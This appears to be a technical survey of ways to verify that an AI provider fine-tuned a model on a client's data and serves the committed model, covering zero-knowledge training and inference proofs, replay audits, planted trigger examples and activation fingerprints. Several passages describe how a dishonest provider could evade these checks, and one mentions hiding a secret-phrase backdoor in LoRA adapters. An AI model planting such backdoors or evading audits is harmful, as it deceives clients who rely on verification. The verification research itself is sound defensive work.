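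Proving fine-tuning takes less computation when the base weights are frozen, mainly because the prover commits to them only once. In *VeriLoRA*, committing to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up to 554 seconds, more than twice as long as proving a training step. If the base weights changed, the prover would have to repeat the commitment after every step. Freezing them also leaves the optimiser with far fewer values to track.

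LoRA reduces the computation less, because the text still has to pass through every frozen layer and the gradient has to pass back through them to reach the adapters. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per weight and token, and LoRA avoids only the two that compute gradients for the base weights.

### Proving every step

VeriLoRA, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, proves a LoRA step in zero knowledge. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same system under an earlier name. ZKLoRA, a different system, proves that a provider applied private adapters correctly when the model produced a reply.

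VeriLoRA's proof of a step has three parts:

1. **Forward pass.** Sumcheck proves the matrix products, and lookup arguments prove the softmax and activation functions.
2. **Backward pass.** The prover works from the loss back to the first layer. It uses more sumchecks for the products and another lookup table for the slope of the activation function. This gives a gradient G for each adapted matrix. When α = r, the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ and the gradient for A is Bᵀ·G, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.
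3. **Update.** The prover shows that it multiplied these gradients by the learning rate and subtracted the results from A and B.

A lookup table cannot hold every possible input to an activation function, so the prover rounds the input and proves that it rounded correctly. For example, it can write 57 as 10 × 6 − 3 and look up the activation for 6. It must also show that the remainder, −3, lies between −5 and 4. Without this check, it could write 57 as 10 × 2 + 37 and use the activation for 2.

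Proving one fine-tuning step on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, takes 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The client can check the proof in under four seconds. For the larger model, proving 1,000 steps would take about 69 GPU-hours.

However, each of these steps trains on only one example. If the time grows in proportion to batch size, 1,000 steps with batches of 32 would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, or three months on one GPU, though the work could be split across several.

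VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about three orders of magnitude, but its measurements for the 3-billion-parameter model, 121.93 seconds per proof against 0.89 seconds for an ordinary training step, give a factor of 137. Xia and colleagues reported a much larger factor, at least 5,000, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary training step used for comparison, which took at most about 0.05 seconds in Xia and colleagues' tests. The time per proof is therefore a better guide to the computational burden than the ratio.

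The larger problem is the proof's limited scope. VeriLoRA does not prove the batch came from the client's dataset, so a company could train on the same example 1,000 times. VeriLoRA also adapts only the value projections, one of several kinds of matrix in each layer, and uses the simplest update rule instead of AdamW. A company that fine-tunes in the usual way would have to change its method to use the proof.

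The printed formula for the backward pass also appears to mistakenly omit the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If the output is x = u + f(u) and f has a slope of 0.1, then x has a slope of 1.1, but a formula without the residual connection gives 0.1. Software that followed the printed formula would produce valid proofs of the wrong gradient. Before relying on a proof of training, a client should have someone compare the relation it proves with the training code.

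### Tying the steps to the client's data

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, by Akgül and colleagues, covers much of what VeriLoRA leaves out. Before training, the company publishes a hash of the settings and a Merkle root for the dataset. Each leaf of the Merkle tree is a hash of an example together with its source, licence and a fingerprint of the code that prepared it. Every step's proof must then show that the batch came from that dataset and that the company followed the AdamW rule with those settings.

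The design allows batches to be sampled publicly or privately. With public sampling, a seed and the step number determine the examples, so the client can recompute every batch and confirm that the run covers the whole dataset. With private sampling, the company proves that each example is in the dataset without revealing which one it is, which adds about 6% to the proving time.

Private sampling can also enforce quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples in each pass through the data. But a quota sets only an upper limit, so a company that used no medical examples would satisfy it. A client who wants proof that the company used all the data should ask for public sampling, which reveals little because the client already has the data.

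The company can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate. Suppose one proof covers the step from state 0 to state 1 and another covers the step from state 1 to state 2. The company proves that both proofs are valid and that the first ends with the same state hash that the second begins with. This new proof covers both steps. Repeatedly combining proofs in pairs reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds. Akgül and colleagues report a 2.6 MB certificate that takes 0.13 seconds to check, while the separate proofs take up 2.2 GB.

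The tolerance in this design could undo much of its protection. The proof accepts a new weight if it is close enough to the exact result, and the default settings allow a difference of at least 0.003. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step. A common learning rate for LoRA is 0.0002, so the permitted error would be about 15 times the size of a correct update. A company could skip the update, or move the weights in the wrong direction, and still pass. Akgül and colleagues report that their proofs rejected altered learning rates, so they may have used a narrower tolerance than the one they describe.

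The paper does not make clear how much of the system was built. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step but does not give the base model's name or size, or identify the proof software. The distributed experiments used simulated clients, and the blockchain checks were emulated. The paper mentions public build files but gives no address for them.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. A pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper counts 10,000. Its reference list gives the wrong authors for Kaizen, the best-known earlier system for proving neural-network training. The design usefully lists what a complete proof should bind, but the timings are weak evidence of what a company could achieve today.

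### Replaying selected steps

If the company can show its records to an auditor, replay is much cheaper than proving every step. The auditor may be the client or someone the client appoints. In Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit, an audit has five phases:

1. **Pre-commit.** The client and the company fix the base weights and settings, and the client commits to the dataset.
2. **Train and commit.** At each step, the company records hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after. It also records the loss and the size of the update. It saves the full state at regular intervals, for example every five steps.
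3. **Seal.** The company publishes a final record that fixes the whole history and the final weights.
4. **Challenge.** A random value drawn after the seal selects the steps to check.
5. **Recompute and verify.** The auditor loads the last checkpoint before each selected step, replays the training from there, and compares the results bit for bit.

Each hash in the record protects against a particular substitution. Xia and colleagues found that without the specification hash, a company could swap the base model undetected. Without the batch hash, it could train on undeclared data, and without the checkpoint hash, it could forge the last part of the run.

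**Using the training log to choose steps.** ReplayAudit uses the company's recorded losses and update sizes to choose which steps to check, whereas a uniform random sample does not use them. It scores each step by how far its update size and change in loss are from typical values. It then draws about 80% of its checks from the highest-scoring 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

In a run of 200 steps, five of them false, ten checks would normally have a 23% chance of selecting at least one false step. That chance rises to 64% if three of the five are among the highest-scoring steps and falls to 5% if none are.

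Xia and colleagues measured the effect on audit time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and runs of 100 steps. In each case, they used enough checks to have a 90% chance of selecting a false step.

| False steps | Among the top 15% | Checks, uniform | Checks, guided | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with four times the learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Ten with four times the learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
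| Five skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Quadrupling the learning rate makes an update unusually large, so it stands out. A skipped update has a size of zero, which was probably harder to spot because the learning rate falls towards zero by the end of the run, making honest updates small too.

These savings are larger than an auditor should expect. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of checks needed using the positions of the false steps, which a real auditor would not know. They then timed the audits on an honest run, so that no audit stopped early.

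A dishonest company could also record ordinary-looking values for its false steps. When Xia and colleagues simulated this for a 200-step run, guided sampling needed 92 checks and uniform sampling needed 74. Guided sampling is therefore best for finding mistakes and careless cheating, but uniform sampling is safer against a company that knows the scoring rule.

Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps and introduced three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw selected ten steps to check, including steps 35 and 51. The auditor's software passed the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the company had recorded an update size of 0 but the replay produced 0.085.

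The audit took 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363. It replayed 34 steps because it had to start from checkpoints and sometimes also check the preceding step. For a job this short, repeating the whole run would have taken only about two and a half times as long as the audit.

Keeping the hashes and checkpoints slows training by less than 1%. Making the computation repeatable slows it much more, by 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model on texts of 512 tokens and by 50% on texts of 2,048 tokens. With this change, all 2,100 steps that Xia and colleagues repeated on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched the originals exactly. The auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the company.

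Replay gives the auditor access to the model, the training states and the batches, so a company that keeps its base weights secret would have to insist on an outside auditor whom both sides trust. The prototype has two further gaps. It draws its random numbers locally instead of from a public beacon, and it checks each batch against a hash without proving that the batch belongs to the client's committed dataset.

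### Planting examples in the data

A client can also test a fine-tuning service without any records from the company. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues add a few copies of real examples to the dataset, with a trigger phrase at the end of each question and a signature phrase at the start of each answer. After training, the client sends some questions with the trigger and looks for the signature. A model that wasn't fine-tuned on the dataset would almost never produce it.

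In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues planted one example for every 200 real ones and required the signature in at least 10% of the tests. Most of the fine-tuned models produced it in more than 90%, and the lowest rate, with Japanese news summaries, was 36%. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the client never sees the weights. The method adds about 1% to the training work and needs about ten queries.

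The reported probabilities of passing by luck, which range from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵, are estimates. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,600 phrases and used the probability of the most likely one, but a more likely phrase may exist. The formula also treats each appearance of the signature as independent, although all the planted examples share one signature, so a company that guessed it once would pass every time. Guessing it is still very unlikely, but the company has easier ways to cheat.

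A company might train on only part of the data and still pass the client's check. Suppose the client plants 50 examples among 10,000 and requires five signatures. A random tenth of the data has about a 57% chance of including at least five planted examples, and a random fifth has about a 98% chance.

The paper calculates that if 25 signatures were required, the company would have to train on about half the data to have an even chance of passing. This assumes that the model learns the signature only for the planted examples it has seen. But the planted examples all contain the same trigger, and in one experiment five were enough for the model to learn it. A company that trained on only five might therefore pass the stricter test too.

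The other way is to find the planted examples. GPT-4o failed to spot them in every dataset of 1,000 examples or more, but much stronger models now exist. A simple search for repeated phrases also worked in some cases. Zhang and colleagues searched for common ten-word phrases in the recipe dataset and in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and reached part of the signature after examining 0.5% of the examples. They consider the attack unreliable because the company would not know which phrase length to search for. But the company could try several lengths and train on everything it found, with little extra work.

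A pass therefore shows that some of the supplied data influenced the model, so the company did not simply return the base model. It does not show which base model the company used, how many steps it ran, whether it added other data, or whether it trained all the weights or only LoRA adapters. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their tests that OpenAI performs fine-tuning "as stated", which is more than the tests show.

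### Proving that the weights are close to the best

A client may not care about the steps if the result is as good as possible, and for some simple models a company can prove directly that it is. Tan, Gascón and colleagues developed such proofs in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), partly because a correct procedure can still produce a biased model. They trained 1,000 simple classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. By choosing among the seeds, a company could reverse up to 13.4% of a reference model's confident predictions and still give a valid proof of every training step.

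Their method requires a *convex* loss. If you draw the graph of a convex function and join any two points on it with a straight line, the line never passes below the graph. The function therefore cannot have a second, higher valley where training might get stuck. Tan and colleagues also require a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² in the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. This makes the loss curve upwards everywhere and leaves exactly one best set of weights, w*. The distance to it then has a simple limit:

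‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

For example, the loss ½(w − 3)² + ¼w² has λ = 0.5 and gradient 1.5w − 3. If the company releases w = 2.1, the gradient there is 0.15, so the best weight is at most 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 away. The verifier can compute this bound without knowing that the best weight is 2, only 0.1 away.

The proof requires computing one gradient over the whole dataset, however many steps the training took. Every example contributes to that gradient, so the proof covers all the data. Tan and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound for every value, so rounding errors can make the stated distance too large but never too small. In their tests on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier, the computation to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than for a proof of the whole training process.

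This fails for language models because their loss is not convex, and LoRA alone is enough to make it non-convex. Suppose a and b are single numbers and the loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, both gradients are zero, but the loss is 1. The loss is 0 at a = 1, b = 1 and also at a = 2, b = 0.5. A zero gradient therefore does not show that the weights are near the best ones, and there is no single best pair. With the penalty added, the gradient at a = b = 0 is still zero.

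Tan and colleagues point to research on rewriting the training of some neural networks as convex problems, including some networks with the attention layers that language models use. Their experiments do not include such networks, and a company would have to solve the rewritten problem instead of training its usual model.

Even if a proof were possible, the client might not want the weights with the lowest training loss. Developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes through the data, because training further to reduce the loss can make the model memorise the examples and do worse on new ones.

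**Comparing the model with a reference.** A weaker claim is possible for a language model: the fine-tuned weights θ_N have a lower loss than a committed reference model θ₀ on a set of texts S,

L(θ_N; S) < L(θ₀; S).

Liang and colleagues support this claim with zkLLMPoT, in which the auditor chooses S after the company has committed to its weights. The client can hold back 200 of its examples for S, so that the company cannot improve the model's results by training it to memorise them. If the average loss per token on these examples falls from 2.1 to 1.6, the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 12% to 20%.

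The client should take the reference commitment from the base model's public release, since the company could otherwise pick a weak one. Even then, the comparison does not show that the company fine-tuned the base model on the client's data. The company could have bought a better model elsewhere, or trained on public texts from the client's field instead. The size of the improvement also does not show how much more the full job would have achieved.

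The company could also prove that θ_N has the form W₀ + (α/r)·BA for the committed base weights and a small r, which would settle which base model was used. An unrelated model of the same shape would almost never differ from the base by matrices of rank as low as 8. Proving this involves no training steps, so it would add little computation.

The provider could still add something the client didn't ask for, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Such a backdoor would hardly change the loss on the client's 200 examples, and it can fit into the same small matrices as the training the client paid for.

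## Proving a reply with an exact integer version of the model

Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the client also needs to know that each reply comes from that model, is complete, and was produced without hidden instructions. A cryptographic proof can establish this for a single reply. But the leading systems prove it for a version of the model that computes only with integers, which may not be the version the company runs.

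### What the relation has to contain

Sable, the system built by Solberg, has a relation that covers a whole reply. Its public statement has five main parts:

- C, the commitment to the weights.
- x, the prompt, as a list of tokens.
- y, the reply, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_G.
- The decoding policy, which sets the maximum length, the stop tokens and the *temperature*. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and 0 means greedy decoding.
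- n, the nonce that the client supplies.

The witness is W, the weights. Hashing n, C, x and the policy together gives a seed r. The relation then has three conditions:

1. C is a commitment to W.
2. At every position t, y_t is the token that the integer model picks, given W, the prompt, the reply so far and a random number derived from r and t.
3. No token before y_G is a stop token, and y_G is either a stop token or the last token that the maximum length allows.

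The statement also includes a fingerprint of the model's rounding tables and other constants. Each item prevents a particular kind of cheating.

| If the relation left out | The provider could |
|---|---|
| The weight commitment | Answer with any model, such as a smaller one |
| Part of the prompt | Add hidden instructions, for example to recommend its own products |
| The decoding policy | Raise the temperature and make odd replies more common |
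| The client's nonce | Try one seed after another until it gets a reply it likes |
| The stopping rule | Cut the reply short, or continue after the model has finished and charge for the extra tokens |
| The tables and constants | Change how the model behaves without touching its weights |

Suppose the model writes "The drug is safe for adults but not for children." A provider that sent only "The drug is safe for adults" would meet the first two conditions, so only the stopping rule would reveal that the reply was cut short.

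The relation refers to tokens, so to check the prompt condition the client has to convert its own question into tokens. It must also see any instructions that the provider puts before the question. A provider that wants to keep those instructions secret cannot use Sable as it stands, because the client would reject a proof for a prompt that includes text it hasn't seen.

The nonce leaves one loophole, because a provider can refuse to answer and wait for the client to try again with a new nonce. If the model gives the answer "bad" a probability of 10%, a provider that chose its own seeds would need about ten attempts to get it. With the client's nonce, it gets one attempt per request, so it would have to refuse about nine requests for every one it answered. Solberg therefore suggests that clients count refusals, or release a nonce only once the provider is bound to answer.

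### One pass, one token or a whole reply

Researchers use the phrase "proof of inference" for three different claims. A proof of one forward pass shows which scores the committed model gives to the possible next tokens. A proof of the next token also shows which token the decoding rule picks from those scores. A proof of a whole reply does this for every token and also shows where the reply ends.

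Proving a reply one token at a time would be wasteful. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the first proof would cover 1,000 tokens, the second 1,001, and so on up to 1,499. Together, the 500 proofs would cover about 625,000 tokens.

A server has to generate tokens one by one because each token depends on the ones before it. The prover already has the whole reply. In these models, the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so one pass over the prompt and the reply gives the scores for every step. The last token of the reply can be left out because nothing follows it, which leaves 1,499 tokens to prove instead of 625,000.

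This works only if a single pass gives exactly the same scores as generating the tokens one by one. Floating-point rounding can make the two differ.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

Sable avoids the problem by defining an integer model in which every rounding has one correct result. Suppose a small part of a model multiplies the inputs 1.7 and 0.4 by the weights 0.31 and −0.58 and adds the products. The exact answer is 0.295. An integer model might store the weights in units of 1/128, as 40 and −74, and the inputs in units of 1/64, as 109 and 26. It then computes

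40 × 109 − 74 × 26 = 2,436

in units of 1/8,192. If the next step expects units of 1/1,024, the model has to divide by 8. This gives 304.5, and Sable's rule is to round halves up, so the result is 305, which stands for about 0.298.

To prove that the rounding is correct, the prover shows that 2,436 + 4 − 8c lies between 0 and 7, where c is the rounded result. The expression equals 0 for c = 305, 8 for c = 304 and −8 for c = 306, so only the correct result, 305, passes.

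The check can accept a false result if the numbers are too large for the prime, because sumcheck and lookup arguments keep only remainders modulo a prime p. If p were 101, as in the earlier sumcheck example, a prover's false claim that 304.5 rounds to 2 would pass. The check would compute 2,440 − 16 = 2,424, which is 24 × 101 and so counts as 0.

Sable's matrix products add up at most 32,768 terms, each no larger than 127 × 127, so each total stays below 529 million, about a quarter of the prime it uses. Solberg proves a similar bound for every other kind of step. These bounds are essential. When Solberg removed one from both the prover and the verifier in a test, the system accepted a forged proof it had previously rejected.

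The bounds also mean that the integer model has no defined output for some inputs. If a value leaves its permitted range, an honest prover cannot complete the proof. No value left its range in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text, or in 160 sequences of random characters, repeated tokens and other unusual input. Someone who knew the weights could still search for an input that pushes a value out of range, which would give a server an excuse to refuse.

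### Proving one layer

In Qwen2.5-32B, each token enters a layer as a list of 5,120 numbers. The integer version of the layer works as follows:

1. It scales each list so that its entries lie between −127 and 127.
2. It multiplies the list by a weight matrix to get *queries*, *keys* and *values*.
3. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives one score for each pair.
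4. It turns the scores into proportions with softmax and uses these to average the values.
5. It multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the original list.
6. It scales the new list, passes it through three more matrices and an activation function, and adds the result again.

Sumcheck proves the matrix products, and lookup arguments prove the scaling, the exponentials and the activation function. A table of exponentials has to be finite, so the model first subtracts each score from the highest one. For the scores 5, 9 and 7, it looks up the differences 4, 0 and 2.

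The lookups also help prove that 9 is the highest score. A prover who claimed 7 would need to look up −2, and the table has no negative inputs. A claim of 10 would pass the lookups, so Sable also requires the prover to identify the key that produced the highest score, and no key produces 10.

After the last layer, the prover has to justify the choice of token. With greedy decoding, it shows that no token in the vocabulary scores higher than the chosen one. With sampling, the model gives the most likely token a whole-number weight of 4,096 and scales the others in proportion. If "safe", "fine" and "bad" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 4,096, 2,048 and 683, which add up to 6,827. A random draw of 0.72 gives 0.72 × 6,827, or 4,915 after rounding down. This is past the 4,096 for "safe" but within the next 2,048, so the token must be "fine".

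The integer model gives a weight of 0 to any token more than 8,192 times less likely than the top one, so it can never produce such a token, though the original model occasionally would.

For 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion values, far more than fit in memory. It therefore goes through the model twice, keeping only one layer's intermediate values at a time and recomputing the rest as needed.

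### From zkLLM to Sable

The first proofs at the scale of a modern language model covered a single forward pass. Xia and colleagues report that in 2024 zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, but it did not cover how tokens were chosen or when the reply ended. In *DeepProve*, however, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) say that zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax.

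*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), worked on a much smaller scale, taking 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor to prove one inference by GPT-2. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token. At that speed, proving a reply of 100 tokens one at a time would take about 36 minutes.

DeepProve proves the finished reply as a whole. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a reply of 100 tokens takes roughly 35 or 70 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. The client can check the proof in at most 3.7 seconds. But the Gemma model has only 270 million parameters, about 1/120 as many as the model that Sable proves.

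Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a Qwen2.5-32B run of 4,096 tokens, including the prompt, and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from newer hardware and from leaving out zero knowledge.

The overhead of 41 to 50 times is relative to Solberg's own software for running the integer model, and that software is slow at reading prompts. On the same processor, a standard server running an ordinary 8-bit version of the model reads a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, and the proof takes about 200 times as long. A provider deciding whether it can afford to prove its replies should compare the proving time with the running time of the software it already uses.

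The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. This is reasonable for an auditor who checks a few replies, but a company could hardly send a file that large with every answer. Speeds are still improving. Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, a system whose vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

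### FlashProve and secret weights

Sable does not suit the company in the example, because the company keeps its weights secret and enough of Sable's proofs would reveal them. The company also could not save money by proving several clients' requests together, since anyone verifying a combined proof needs every prompt and reply in it.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, hides the weights. It also replaces the model with an integer version and uses tables for the non-linear steps. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of this kind as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that the model produced each response.

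The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prover runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor with about 290 GB of ordinary memory. It fits because it works only with the roughly 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token and loads the weights a few layers at a time.

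According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a default FlashProve proof takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens and shows only that the next token is the model's greedy choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that leaves the provider some freedom at each token. Neither setting checks random sampling or detects that the provider has cut a reply short.

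Nearly all the tokens counted in the reported speed of about 110 tokens a second are input. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) takes the figure from the software's performance guide, where the prover handles 24 requests together in about 221 seconds. With the default setting, the prover proves 24 new tokens in that time, or about one every nine seconds.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper that describes another way of checking replies and shares the model's name by coincidence, reports that proving a request on its own takes 58.8 seconds. A 200-token reply would need 200 proofs with the default setting. Even in groups of 24, generating them would occupy an H100 for about half an hour, and the proofs would total 3.8 GB.

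Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times the processor time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The client takes 17 to 21 seconds to check an 18.78 MB proof. These figures look similar to Sable's, but each FlashProve proof covers at most 1,024 tokens and by default supports a narrower claim.

Keeping the weights secret requires a commitment that takes the provider about 39 minutes to make. This commitment supports at most 688,127 batches, whereas Sable's works for any number of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to make a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests.

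A commitment that hides the weights contains secret random values, so an outsider cannot recompute it from the model's files. With Sable, anyone who downloads a public model can check that the commitment matches it. A client of a secret model needs other evidence that the commitment contains the model the company advertised.

The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is complete, sound and zero knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. A cautious client could use the Lean verifier for important replies.

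Nobody has formally checked the prover. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could make honest proofs fail. It could also leak the weights, because secrecy depends on what the prover puts into the file. The company that owns the weights therefore has more reason than the client to review that code. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

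### The model that the client actually gets

The Lean theorems and Sable's bounds concern an integer model, and neither shows that this model behaves like the original. Solberg measured the difference for Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text. The integer model and the usual 16-bit version chose the same greedy token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer model's *perplexity* was 8.3% higher. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

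Rounding to 8 bits does not by itself explain the loss. For the newer Qwen3-32B, an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version stayed much closer to the original than the integer model did:

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Same greedy token as the original | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | | 7.44 | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary 8-bit | 94.8% | 7.48 | 81.9% | 94.3% |
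| Sable's integer model | 82.4% | 7.93 | 80.4% | 92.2% |

A loss of one or two points on a test may be acceptable, but the integer model's behaviour changed more than its scores suggest. On the mathematics test, 527 of its 1,319 answers began in a long step-by-step style, compared with 92 of the original's. A client who had chosen the original for its short answers might well notice the difference.

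More precise arithmetic, with 12 bits for the queries and keys, would close about a third of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer for 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384. FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but they come from a different model, and the team did not test the model's abilities.

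The simplest solution is for the provider to serve the integer model itself. This need not be slow. With one user, Solberg's software generates 27.5 tokens a second, compared with 25.3 for the ordinary 8-bit version and 21.0 for the 16-bit one. With 32 users at once, it reaches 79% of the 8-bit version's speed, although it takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. The provider would also have to repeat its tests on the integer model, because the original model's scores may not carry over.

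A provider that keeps serving the original model will often be unable to prove its replies with the integer version. If the two models agreed on each token independently with a probability of 86.3%, a ten-token reply would match only 23% of the time. Agreement may be higher on text that a model writes itself, but the two are more likely to diverge in longer replies, and after the first different token they are continuing different texts.

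The client could accept some mismatches, but this would weaken the proof considerably. To accept an honest provider of Qwen3-32B, it would have to tolerate different tokens at about 18% of positions. Secretly switching to the ordinary 8-bit version changes only about 5% of tokens, so a provider could do that without being noticed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) criticises earlier systems for this gap between the integer model and the floating-point model that providers normally serve. Unless the provider serves the integer model or can justify the difference, a valid proof describes a model that the client is not using.

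## Proving a reply from the model as it is actually served

If the company keeps serving its original floating-point model, the client needs a proof about that model and not about an integer copy. Song lists ways in which a provider could save money without the client noticing:

- It answers with a smaller model when traffic is heavy.
- It stores the weights in a coarser number format, such as 4 bits instead of 16.
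- It skips layers or drops the early part of a long conversation.
- It changes the hidden prompt or cuts back the model's hidden reasoning.
- It sends a stored reply to an earlier, similar question.

Honest mistakes can do as much damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. The paper also cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a rough measure of how the model calls tools.

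### From "exact" to "close enough"

A verifier cannot require an ordinary server to produce bit-identical results, because even the number of requests the server is handling can change how numbers are rounded. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured how wide the tolerance should be for several small models. They ran each model on sequences of three tokens, recorded its scores for every possible next token, and added up the differences between two runs.

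| What changed between the runs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the batch size (largest difference) | 4 | 11 |
| One step of fine-tuning (smallest difference) | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit weights (smallest difference) | 3,499 | 8,746 |

They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which leaves a wide margin on the dishonest side. The margin on the honest side is narrower, and a different type of processor might add more noise than a different batch size does.

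A tolerance like this determines when a value counts as wrong. If the verifier checks only a sample of the computation, it also needs a limit on how much of the computation may be wrong. The claim is then that less than a stated share of the computation is outside the tolerance, rather than that the computation is exact. Both limits belong in the public statement, because a model that needs less compute could satisfy them if they were loose enough.

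### Checks by someone who holds the weights

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations of the model's last layer for every 32 tokens it generates. Large activations make a better fingerprint because rounding disturbs small ones more. A value near zero often results from two large numbers canceling.

The provider encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for the full activations. The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply, finds the 128 largest activations itself, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the provider's largest activations were at different positions, the polynomial gives meaningless values at the positions the verifier found.

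The comparison follows the way computers store numbers. The 16-bit format bf16 stores 5.25 as 4 × (1 + 40/128), and the next number it can represent is 4 × (1 + 41/128), or 5.28125. If both sides have the same power of two, here 4, the verifier compares the fractions, here 40 and 41. It rejects the reply in any of three cases:

- More than 90 of the 128 powers of two differ.
- The fractions differ by more than 10 on average.
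- The median difference between the fractions is more than 8.

In honest runs on different processors and software, the worst results were 28, 6.3 and 4.

Ong and colleagues report that, with 2,000 prompts for each model, the verifier accepted every honest reply and rejected every reply from another model. It also detected hidden prompts, including a short instruction to praise tacos. But seeing no false alarms in 2,000 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 false accusations per million honest replies.

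The method is weaker at detecting coarser number formats. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses such changes.

A larger gap is that the fingerprint does not show which model chose the words. A provider could write the reply with a small model, then run the large one over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. This could still save money, because Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates text.

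**Checking the choice of tokens.** Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with Token-DiFR, which requires the provider and the verifier to share a random seed. Many servers sample by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. With the seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| fine | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
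| bad | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The correct choice is "fine". If the provider returned "safe", the margin is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but "bad" has a margin of 2.3, which is too large for rounding to explain. The verifier averages these margins over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, so their margin was zero.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and consider only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. For 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 after 300 tokens. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the attention cache, which holds the keys and values for earlier tokens. Token-DiFR can therefore detect a crude substitution within one long reply, but it needs a batch of replies to detect subtler changes. A provider that cheats on only a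 few replies in each batch will have a lower average margin than one that cheats on all of them, and will be harder to detect.

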